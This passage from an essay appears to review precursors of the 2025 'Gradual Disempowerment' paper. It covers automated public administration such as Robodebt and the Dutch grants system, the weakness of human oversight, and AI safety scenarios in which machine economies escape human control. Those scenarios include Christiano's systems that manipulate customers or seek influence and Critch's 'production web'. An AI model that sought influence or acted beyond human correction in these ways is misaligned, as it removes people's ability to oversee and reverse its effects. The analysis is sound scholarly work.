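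Of all the works discussed here, Dafoe's article explains competitive pressure most clearly. It shows how drift can happen without anyone wanting the outcome, because those who resist it tend to lose. It also implies that arrangements that are good for people will last only while they help a society compete, or at least do not hold it back. Kulveit and colleagues are more specific in their account of implicit alignment. They identify which human contributions have made it advantageous to treat people well, and predict what will happen when AI supplies them instead.

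Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe, whose article engages with Winner's work on autonomous technology. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner quotes Ellul at length, discusses Mumford, and names Weizenbaum in the preface. A reader who started from the 2025 paper's bibliography could therefore have reached the older literature in two or three steps, so the two literatures were not completely separate. This does not show that any of the six authors followed those citations.

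## Automated decisions and the loss of human judgement in public offices

Ellul, Winner and Dafoe wrote about whole societies. Researchers in public administration, engineering psychology and law worked on a smaller scale, where changes are easier to observe. They studied people who still sign decisions or sit at control panels but no longer decide much. This research is relevant to the 2025 paper's claims about the state, and Kulveit and colleagues knew some of it, since they cite Lipsky, the public-administration scholars Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno, and the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt.

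### Officials who make policy at the counter

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. These public employees deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties, meaning they are free to judge how a rule applies to each case. He argued that their many small decisions add up to a government's actual policy. For example, a legislature may promise help to people in need, but a welfare worker decides whether an applicant who owns a car counts as needy.

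Lipsky didn't think officials used their discretion especially well. Large classes and caseloads forced them to treat people in batches, and under that pressure some fell back on favouritism or stereotypes. Their clients could rarely go elsewhere. A poor family had to accept the local school, police and welfare office, and anyone who protested risked annoying the worker whose help they needed.

He was writing shortly after Proposition 13, the 1978 vote in which Californians cut their property taxes, when governments were looking for savings. He thought they could further automate and regulate their dealings with citizens, drift towards fewer and more standardised services, or restore human contact where a service requires judgement. He doubted that automation and regulation could go very far, because society was not ready to hand decisions about people to machines and fixed formats. That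 was a reasonable guess for teaching and nursing, but some governments had already started to hand over decisions about grants, benefits and fines.

Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, distinguishes the discretion that rules grant to an official from the discretion that the official uses. Once computers arrive, an official can keep all the discretion the rules grant but come to use almost none of it, and an organisation chart would not show the change.

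### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed this change through two Dutch public agencies. Their longer case is student grants.

At first, officials at the State Student Grants Department judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. Officials might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

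In the mid-1960s the department began using computers to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it. A template for the decision letter required a fixed set of possible decisions, which required a standard way of assessing cases, which in turn required a fixed list of facts to collect. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but they could do little except accept or reject the result that the computer proposed.

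A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in great detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had allocated grants. The computer calculated and printed the result, and a person considered the application only if the student objected. The agency reorganised again around 1996. Students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency connected its computers to those of the tax authorities and the municipalities. The remaining staff mostly maintained the system, managed it or answered questions and objections.

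| Stage | Who settles an ordinary case | Main use of the computer | Who has discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | An official who often knows the applicant | Storing records | The official, subject to a superior's signature |
| Screen-level | Staff who enter data and accept the computed result | Assessing the case | Officials have little; designers have more |
| System-level | Nobody, unless the citizen objects | Running the whole process and exchanging data with other agencies | System designers, legal specialists and IT experts |

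The Dutch made a similar change to speeding fines almost at once, in 1990. Previously, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge might still review it. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a central collection agency posted the fine without anyone assessing the offence. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit was now the same whatever the circumstances. Drivers who proved that a road sign had been missing could previously get the fine reduced, but the new law did not allow even that. At first, the agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

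Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in both agencies passed to the people who turned laws into software, because they had to decide what a vague term meant and which records to combine. The designers of the grants system coded a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. A mistake in the code affected every student it applied to, rather than only those whose cases one official handled.

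Automation also brought real gains, because software applies the same rule to every student. The two authors cite a study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems, programs that apply coded rules, fully supported them. Most of the errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily, so combining an official with a computer may not be a safe compromise.

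They contrast these gains with what they call digital rigidity. A rule can produce an absurd result when nobody is allowed to consider the facts it leaves out, and a citizen with an unusual case has no one to persuade. They think this makes public administration less responsive and less legitimate.

Their account of how it happened is close to the 2025 idea of drift. Ministers and politicians approved each new regulation and each investment in computers, but they never explicitly debated whether they wanted the kind of agency that resulted. The changes also reinforced one another. Once an agency had computers, its managers had more reason to centralise the work and standardise the rules, which made more computing worthwhile.

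Two Dutch agencies are a narrow base for a general theory, so the claim is limited to large offices that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules. It leaves open whether anything comparable would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

### Why supervising a machine is harder than doing the work

Keeping a person in place to watch the software and step in when it goes wrong is an obvious precaution, but it often disappoints. Engineers tried it in chemical plants and cockpits long before welfare offices did. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why it falls short. A designer who considers human operators unreliable tries to remove them, automates whatever is easy to specify, and leaves the operators with the rest, including the emergencies.

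Operators are then badly prepared for those emergencies. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. After a long period of only watching, the same person overshoots and cannot easily tell whether the swings on the dial come from a fault or from their own corrections. Operators also need a current picture of the process in their heads. People who controlled plants by hand came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one. Someone who takes over from automatic control in a crisis doesn't have time to do this.

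People are poor at keeping watch. Vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which little happens. An alarm helps, but somebody must notice when it fails. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

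Her most serious objection is that managers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to confirm that those decisions are right. She asks how human judgement can be adequate for checking a decision if it was inadequate for making it, and calls the checking "an impossible task".

She adds that the people supervising automated plants in the early 1980s had mostly run them by hand, and still relied on the skills they had learned that way. Their successors would never have had those skills, so the quality of supervision could decline for a generation after the machinery had stopped changing, without any incident to reveal it.

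In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this in the laboratory. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system to help with it, and varied how much of the decision stayed with the person, from doing the task unaided to leaving it wholly to the program. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to carry on alone. The researchers measured how long people took to decide and how well they understood the situation, which psychologists call situation awareness.

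Endsley and Kiris found that people with low awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. How much control a person had kept made a large difference. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. Participants under automation could still take in the information in front of them, but understood less of what it meant.

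Endsley tested more combinations with David Kaber in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people worked through simulations that included several automation failures. For each task, either the person or the computer did the work: monitoring the display, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the chosen action, but this arrangement slowed their recovery after a failure. When the computer chose the option, they had a lighter workload and understood the situation slightly better. The experiment therefore doesn't support a rule that each additional piece of automation makes the supervisor worse.

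These findings apply only partly to a public office. A welfare official has days to review a case, so the frantic minutes after a cockpit failure have no close equivalent. The loss of skill and the lack of an independent standard are much more relevant. An official who has never assessed a family's income by hand has little to compare with the figure on the screen. Bainbridge shares the concern about speed found in the 2025 paper, but her argument about lost practice would apply even to a slow and simple machine.

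### Due process and the human in the loop

Danielle Keats Citron, an American law professor, brought the problem to administrative law in her 2008 article "Technological Due Process". Due process is the legal guarantee that a government will tell people about a decision against them and let them contest it. Citron argued that automation undermined both parts of this guarantee, because people received notices that gave no usable reasons and the officials who heard their appeals tended to trust the computer.

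Citron's most striking case was the Colorado Benefits Management System. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and the state made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions about medical aid, food stamps and other benefits. Nobody in the legislature had voted for those rules. American agencies normally have to publish proposed rule changes and invite comments, but the programmers had in effect changed the rules without doing so. Citron wanted agencies to keep an audit trail of the rules applied in each case, test their software against known examples and warn hearing officers about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily.

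Citron had worked mostly from legal records and official audits, while the political scientist Virginia Eubanks interviewed the people affected for her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. One of its cases is Indiana, which hired a group of companies led by IBM in 2006 to automate welfare applications. Families who had dealt with one caseworker now dealt with a call centre, where whichever worker was free handled the next task on the file. A missing signature or a missed phone call could count as failure to cooperate. Over three years the state denied more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before. One woman, Omega Young, lost her medical cover after missing a telephone appointment because she was in hospital with cancer.

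Eubanks also visited Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who took calls about child neglect received a computer-generated risk score for each family. The score was supposed to support their judgement, but she found that some screeners wanted to change their own assessments after seeing it. They still had the authority to disagree but were learning not to use it, even though their work involved neither long periods of monitoring nor a reactor emergency.

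Lawmakers have relied heavily on human review. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policies from around the world for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Twenty-three were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk score. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when the algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so the term excludes a parliament's review of a whole system before anyone uses it.

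The policies take three approaches. The least demanding restrict fully automated decisions, as the European Union's data-protection law does for decisions with significant effects. Others require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green found that most research counted against all three. An agency can satisfy the first by having someone approve every result. The other two depend on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong, which they do unreliably, sometimes accepting bad advice and sometimes overriding good advice.

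His second, more political criticism is that a legislature may permit an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected if it believes that a person will catch mistakes. When a mistake harms somebody, the agency and the software company can blame the official who approved it. A safeguard that does not work may leave people worse protected than no safeguard, because it ends the argument about whether the agency should use the tool.

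Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, with evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He does not conclude that governments should ban algorithms or let them decide alone. His proposal moves human judgement earlier, when there is time to think and the algorithm is still easy to reject. It depends on citizens and their representatives taking an interest in software before it has harmed anyone, which Winner's history of late campaigns gives some reason to doubt.

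A more recent experiment supports his first criticism. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* in 2025. They asked 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, to make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Participants followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they prioritised their company's interests and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment involved no real applicants, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work, although real offices bring heavier workloads.

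The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Its drafters knew that overseers may rely too much on a system's output, and the Act says they should be able to remain aware of this automation bias. It will be a while before anyone can judge the result, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

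### Robodebt

Robodebt, as it is popularly known, was a scheme the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the yearly earnings employers had reported to the tax office. Its compliance officers had long used mismatches between the two as leads. Before Robodebt, they examined about 20,000 cases a year and could phone an employer and ask for payslips.

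From 2016, software generated the letters, at times about 20,000 a week, and recipients were asked to explain the difference themselves. Many no longer had payslips from several years earlier. If recipients could not supply payslips or did not reply, the software divided their yearly earnings evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, then loses their job and claims unemployment benefit for the other 13.

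1. The person really earned A$2,000 a fortnight while working and nothing while on benefit. They correctly declared zero income each fortnight and received the full payment.
2. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefit.
3. The person now seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 altogether.
4. Under the rules of about 2016, a recipient could earn A$104 a fortnight without penalty. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar up to A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would therefore reduce it by A$75 plus A$447.60, which makes A$522.60.
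5. Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt comes to A$6,793.80. The real debt is zero.

The calculation leaves out small adjustments such as credits for people starting work. A single adult received about A$530 a fortnight at the time, so the government would be demanding almost all of the money back. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. People who move between casual jobs and unemployment are the least likely to have such steady earnings, and they were a large share of the people Centrelink was checking. The law required Centrelink to assess income fortnight by fortnight, so an average alone could not prove that anyone owed money.

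In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement for the people affected. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence from the families of people who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. It put the scheme's net cost to the government at about A$565 million, whereas ministers had expected it to save more than A$1 billion. The commission made 57 recommendations, including clear routes of appeal against automated decisions and the release of agencies' rules and algorithms to independent experts.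 Bovens and Zouridis had recommended public access to agencies' decision trees and checklists in 2002.

In their terms, Robodebt was a system-level operation, because a debt could be created without anyone considering the case. It also went further than the Dutch grants system, which automated a calculation that the law prescribed. Robodebt automated one that the law did not allow, and left recipients to find the evidence against it. None of this required AI, since the central step was a division by 26.

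Robodebt does not fit the idea of unplanned drift well. The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful without a change in legislation, but that the proposal that reached the cabinet stated no such change was necessary. Officials later heard further doubts and carried on. Staff could see the errors too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her superiors in 2017 about wrong debts, but she had no power to stop the software issuing them. The harm came partly from incentives to save money and partly from particular people who withheld or ignored bad news.

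### How much of the 2025 argument this research contains

Bovens and Zouridis describe officials who gradually lost their discretion through a series of sensible improvements, without anyone deciding to take it from them. Their clear, checkable account describes the gap between formal and real control more precisely than Ellul or Winner did, because it specifies what an official could still do in 1965, 1983 and 1996. As far as the state is concerned, the 2025 account of gradual disempowerment is a rediscovery in Merton's sense.

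A student grants department faces no competitive pressure, since it has no rival and, as Lipsky stressed, its clients cannot go elsewhere. Managers automated because they had many cases and wanted to save money. This may weaken the 2025 argument, which relies heavily on competition, because offices with no competitors automated early and thoroughly. It could also strengthen the argument, because a treaty or truce between rivals would not remove an agency's wish to save money.

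The two literatures are harder to compare on implicit alignment. Both predict that replacing human labour and thought in an institution will make it less responsive to people, but for different reasons. In the Dutch account, an agency becomes rigid because no one in it can notice an unusual case and make an exception, whereas in the 2025 account, a state loses its motive to care about its citizens once it no longer needs them. An agency could become rigid in this way and still mean well, so the earlier work anticipated the 2025 argument without making it.

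These writers say little about mutual reinforcement. Computers, central management and detailed rules strengthened one another inside the Dutch agencies, but nobody in this group traced the effect from the office to the wider economy or culture and back. They address permanence only partly. Bainbridge explains how the ability to take back control can disappear with the people who had it, though she was writing about operators of industrial plants and recommended simulators and regular practice as remedies. Citron and Green likewise thought that law could put things right.

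Robodebt gives some support to that confidence. Newspapers reported false debts from late 2016, and recipients collected their stories on the website Not My Debt. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. Centrelink did not appeal, the ruling stayed unpublished, and the scheme continued for over two years. Victoria Legal Aid then took Madeleine Masterton's and Deanna Amato's cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that Amato's debt was invalid. It announced refunds in 2020, a new government set up the Royal Commission in 2022, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Indiana had also cancelled its automation contract, in 2009.

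So an automated state can lose control of its errors for years and still recover. The people who won in Australia also had little economic power: many were unemployed, and the government hardly depended on them for taxes or labour. They won through courts, journalists and an election, which suggests that rights and votes can protect people whom the state doesn't need very much. That counts against any reading of implicit alignment in which states serve people only because they are economically useful.

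Kulveit and colleagues, however, observe that even the worst institutions of the past relied on human participation, which left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Every step in stopping Robodebt relied on people: lawyers who took the cases, reporters, a tribunal member and judges. The 2025 argument concerns a future in which AI does much of that work too, so a case from 2019 cannot test it.

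The cases where human judgement was restored are also a biased sample. Robodebt and the Indiana contract ended because they failed badly and in public. Dutch drivers still get speeding fines from cameras, and there is no comparable movement to bring back police officers who could let them off with a warning. If human judgement disappears for good anywhere, it will more likely be in offices like the one that issues these fines, where the software works well enough that few people object.

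## Slow structural harm in AI ethics and AI safety writing before 2025

Officials in the Netherlands and Australia lost their discretion to software their own governments had ordered. By the 2010s a few private companies held far more data and computing power than any welfare office, and researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety were writing about what this could do to people's control over society. Much of what they described is structural harm, which arises from incentives and institutions rather than from a single faulty system or ill-meaning actor. They disagreed about who gains from it. AI ethics writers described power passing from the public to companies and governments, whereas AI safety writers feared that eventually no human would hold it.

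### Power passing from the public to companies

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the American law professor Frank Pasquale studied credit scoring, internet search and finance, where companies rate people and investments using methods protected as trade secrets. The companies learn more and more about the public, but neither the public nor regulators can find out how the companies make decisions. In 2008, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of lowering people's credit limits for using their cards at places such as bars and marriage counsellors, without telling them it did this. Pasquale argued that people lose influence because they cannot contest rules that are kept secret from them. He also thought companies and government agencies had become too entangled for citizens to rely on one to check the other, but he expected disclosure laws and stronger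 regulators to help.

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, gave a more ambitious account in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, published in January 2019. Companies such as Google and Facebook collect far more data about people's behaviour than they need to run their services. They use the surplus to predict what people will do, then sell the predictions, mostly to advertisers. The surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it, so the companies always have a reason to steer their users.

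A less famous passage near the end of the book matters more for the question of who came first. Zuboff argued that older companies had needed the public as customers and workers, and that this need had helped bring about democracy. She drew on historical research about Britain, where elites who depended on the mass of the population had conceded political rights to it. The new companies sell to other businesses and employ few people. She pointed out that General Motors had more employees in the depths of the Great Depression than Google or Facebook had at their peak market value. She thought this left the companies structurally independent of the public and therefore indifferent to it.

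This is the economic half of implicit alignment, which Ellul, Mumford, Weizenbaum and Winner had all missed. Zuboff's version is an anticipation in Merton's sense rather than a full equivalent. The companies she describes still need people whose behavior they can watch and steer, whereas in the 2025 account AI eventually makes people unnecessary in every role. She also believed the public could still win through democratic politics.

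In July 2020 *Nature* published "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power", a short comment by Pratyusha Kalluri, a doctoral student at Stanford. Kalluri argues that police forces, advertisers and similar institutions decide what AI systems do, while the people the systems classify supply the data but have little say. Correcting the bias in such a system does not give those people more say. If facial recognition identifies everyone equally well, an oppressive police force becomes more effective. Kalluri describes the transfer of power clearly but gives no reason why it should continue or become permanent.

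Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces AI systems back to the materials and labour they use, from a lithium mine in Nevada to an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where software sets the pace of work. Only the largest companies and states can assemble the minerals, energy, cheap labour and data, so they decide what AI is for and use it to strengthen their position. Crawford did not think technology was escaping human control. She criticised both those who expect AI to solve every problem and those who fear it as the greatest danger, because she thought both groups placed power in the technology rather than with its owners. Like many STS scholars, she would probably not want credit for the 2025 argument.

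Later that year Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had co-founded the AI Now Institute, explained in "The Steep Cost of Capture" why independent scrutiny of these companies might weaken. She argued that advances in AI since about 2012 had come mainly from more data and computing power, which a few companies control. University researchers who want to work at the forefront of the field need those companies' computers, money or jobs, which makes them hesitate to criticise the companies. She compared this with the American military's influence on universities during the Cold War. Her account includes a form of competitive pressure, since researchers who refuse the companies' resources fall behind those who accept them. It also links economic power to public knowledge, because the companies pay for much of the research that might expose them.

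The sociologist Gina Neff brought several of these arguments together just before the 2025 paper appeared. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, an essay published on 22 January, about a week ahead of *Gradual Disempowerment*, attributes four anti-democratic characteristics to AI as companies now build and sell it:

1. It centralises control.
2. It feeds an ideology of economic growth.
3. Its promoters put efficiency before accountability.
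4. It gives its owners power that nobody can check.

She had presented the argument as a talk at Columbia University in November 2024, in the week of Donald Trump's re-election.

Neff starts from Winner's question whether technical things have politics, and accepts that historians largely reject the famous claim about Robert Moses's motives for building low bridges. Her own evidence concerns infrastructure. Amazon began by selling books and went on to sell computing services to other companies, which put it at the centre of the internet's growth. Two American companies now control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. Governments that hope for growth are reluctant to interfere. A British minister, Peter Kyle, said that AI already on the market could raise productivity growth to 5% a year for five years, and Neff observes that anyone who calls for regulation of the technology industry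 immediately seems to be against growth. The belief that technology will bring growth thus protects economically powerful companies from the state, a link between economy, culture and politics much like those Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Neff also treats talk of existential risk as part of the problem. She writes that at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, companies presented themselves as the only real experts and suggested that governments could never manage such threats. In her view, the AI safety agenda could help remove AI from public control. Her essay ends with reasons for hope, including the ways workers adapt and resist AI tools, so she does not claim the loss is permanent.

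### From whimpers to a machine economy

The AI safety line starts earlier, with Bostrom (2002). *Existential Risks* is mostly about sudden disasters, but it also describes a slow kind called a "whimper", in which a civilisation survives and may reach a very high level of technology, but changes gradually and irrevocably until little of what people value is left. In Bostrom's main example, which is evolutionary, beings that spend everything on copying themselves and expanding could crowd out beings that spend some of their resources on pleasure, art or friendship, without anyone wanting that result. He warned that such a process might be impossible to stop once it had started. According to Moore's (2016) summary for the website Clearer Thinking, Bostrom used a separate category, "shrieks", for cases such as a few people using the first superintelligent computer to rule everyone else for ever.

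Bostrom's idea of a whimper already combines drift, competitive pressure and permanence. But he was thinking of a distant future, perhaps involving a race to colonise space, and his example does not cover why present-day governments or markets serve people.

In February 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought the subject closer to current policy with a short Lawfare essay, "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure". Policymakers usually sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, which focused attention on the last person or machine in a chain of events. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them to consider the conditions that made the event likely as well. After an avalanche, they suggested, it can be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. If AI helped a country find its rival's nuclear submarines, for example, the rival might fear losing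 its ability to retaliate and become readier to strike first, even though the software worked perfectly and nobody had misused it. The essay explains how harm can occur without a culprit, but it focuses more on war and instability than on people's influence over their own institutions.

Five weeks later, on 17 March, Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *What failure looks like* (2019) came much closer. Christiano rejected the stereotype of a malicious system that suddenly overpowers its makers. In the first of his two scenarios, machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", which leads to what he calls a slow-rolling catastrophe. Profit is easier to measure than benefit to customers, and reported crimes are easier to count than all crimes. The gap between the measure and the aim is tolerable while people pursue both with moderate skill. It widens as AI systems learn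 by trial and error to raise the measured number, for example by manipulating customers or discouraging victims from reporting crimes.

In Christiano's first scenario, people might notice that something is wrong and still be unable to correct it, because the information they rely on comes from the AI systems causing the problem. Countries that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought that people might never all agree that things had gone off course, and that they would eventually lose any real ability to influence where society was heading. In his second, more abrupt scenario, some trained systems come to seek influence for its own sake, and many of them fail at once during a crisis.

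Christiano's first scenario contains drift, competitive pressure and permanence in much the same form as the 2025 paper, and also makes the paper's fourth claim, that AI pursues bad incentives more effectively than people do. It does not include implicit alignment. In his account, things go wrong because the measures are poor substitutes for the aims, which could happen even in an economy that still needed every worker. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why the loss would be hard to undo. Once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the system they had built would be strong enough to stop them from dismantling it.

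Implicit alignment, at least for the economy, appeared in June 2020. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out 29 directions for technical research. They were mainly interested in what they called prepotent AI, meaning technology that would change the world at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop. A short passage on economic displacement explains how an ordinary economy might become prepotent:

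1. AI systems gradually replace workers until machines carry out most trade and consumption. The two researchers call this bleak but not yet a threat to survival.
2. Companies that run themselves move into mining, oil and forestry, and supply raw materials to other such companies.
3. If these companies can sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity loses its "trade leverage" over them.
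4. Nobody in particular has deployed this economy, so nobody has taken precautions for it as a whole.
5. Its use of resources and its waste eventually make the planet unfit for people, who need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and clean water. Machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars.

"Trade leverage" is the same influence that Kulveit and colleagues later said people have as workers and consumers. David Krueger co-wrote both works, which explains the similarity. Critch and Krueger also named the corresponding remedy, finding ways to keep people economically relevant. They did not extend the argument to governments that need taxpayers and soldiers, or to beliefs that need people to hold them. They credited a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing with the underlying idea that a machine economy could become unstoppable.

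Critch and Krueger also described what they call human enfeeblement, which resembles Bainbridge's worry about operators who lose their skills. They warned that if machines do most of the work, people may become physically and mentally weaker, and then mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. They proposed tracking abilities such as attention span, literacy and numeracy to detect any decline.

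### The production web

In March 2021, Andrew Critch posted a story about the machine economy, the "production web", on LessWrong. It reached a wider audience two years later in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of AI risks he wrote with Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. *TASRA* sorts risks by accountability, based on who caused the harm, whether they acted together and whether they meant it. The production web is its example of responsibility spread so widely that no one is accountable. A small real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes.

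The story runs as follows:

1. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their job. Another version does engineering work, including improvements to the assistant itself.
2. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Prices fall, many dismissed workers receive generous severance pay, and the quality of life rises in almost every country.
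3. Some companies keep people at the centre of their work out of principle. They cannot match their rivals' prices, and they either close or automate.
4. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they respond more quickly. A group of them in materials, property, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can soon keep going without supplies from anyone outside the group.
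5. Auditors find no records that a person can read. Even the members of the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
6. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies no longer have to please anybody, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out.
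7. At best, people manage to shut the companies down and live through decades of hardship, possibly including famine. At worst there is a war, or humanity dies out.

Critch and Russell attribute the outcome to competition on speed and people's failure to agree on when to slow down. They add that companies in a closed web have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". This is the implicit alignment argument for the economy, covering both production and consumption. The rest of the story includes drift, competitive pressure and permanence. It has less about mutual reinforcement, though Critch and Russell do compare the AI industry with oil and tobacco companies, which have spent heavily to weaken their regulators.

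The production web also comes closer than the 2025 paper to explaining how owners lose control. The software has learned its goals by imitating human business leaders, so it pursues a blend of profit, size, market share and status that nobody wrote down, and the boards cannot inspect it. Still, a story can show only that a sequence of events is coherent. The fifth step is the doubtful one, because a board that could not understand its company would have good reason to stop the company before the public came to depend on it. Critch and Russell answer that the change is too gradual for anyone to act on. They support this with comparisons, such as ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else. These comparisons show how dependence develops, but not that the boards of many companies would all fail to act in time.

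Critch and Russell lead into the story with another one, on a subject from AI ethics. Employers use a freely available program to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, some of them steal to get by, and the police, using the same program, look for thieves among the unemployed. Each arrest makes the next prediction worse. Critch and Russell then ask how all of humanity could become "similarly disempowered". Fairness researchers had been writing about such loops for years. In 2016, for instance, Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how crime-prediction software can keep sending police back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. *TASRA* cites an economics paper on unemployment and crime but nothing by Lum and Isaac.

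### Leggett and Kasirzadeh

Dominic Leggett drew on the ideas of both communities in "Feeding the Beast: Superintelligence, Corporate Capitalism and the End of Humanity". He presented it at the 2021 Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which attracts researchers from both. He argued that the dangerous superintelligence that philosophers had warned about might already exist, in the form of corporate capitalism. In 2017, the science-fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross had separately compared companies to the hostile AI that technology executives said they feared.

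Leggett's thesis describes a threat to humanity's existence that nobody has to plan, but it fits badly with implicit alignment, the idea that institutions' need for people protects people. Corporations already depend on workers and customers. If they are ruining humanity anyway, this protection must be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Climate change lends this some support, since companies with human employees and customers produced most of the emissions.

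The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, then at the University of Edinburgh, had helped write a widely used list of the ethical and social risks of language models. In January 2024 she argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) that researchers had been wrong to treat such risks as separate from existential ones. In the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions can gradually weaken society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions are the familiar concerns of AI ethics, including unfair decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability. She compares the process to climate change, to which each emission contributes very little.

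Kasirzadeh develops this idea in a revised version of the paper, finished no earlier than the last days of 2024. A journal version followed in 2025. She uses systems analysis, the study of how a disturbance spreads through connected parts, to trace disturbances through the economy, politics and the military. In one feedback loop, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

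Her example is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal income has failed because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Forged videos have made rational public discussion almost impossible. Attackers then use AI to knock out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people cannot cooperate because they no longer trust any source of news. Riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

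Kasirzadeh's scenario is the clearest statement of mutual reinforcement before 2025, since every disruption makes the others worse. It ends in a breakdown, with the electricity off and institutions unable to function. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, institutions may function extremely well and growth may be high, but the institutions no longer serve people. Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes deliberate attackers, and it doesn't depend on institutions ceasing to need human labour. A government could reduce the risk she describes with spare power stations and better security, but these wouldn't do much to stop people losing economic influence.

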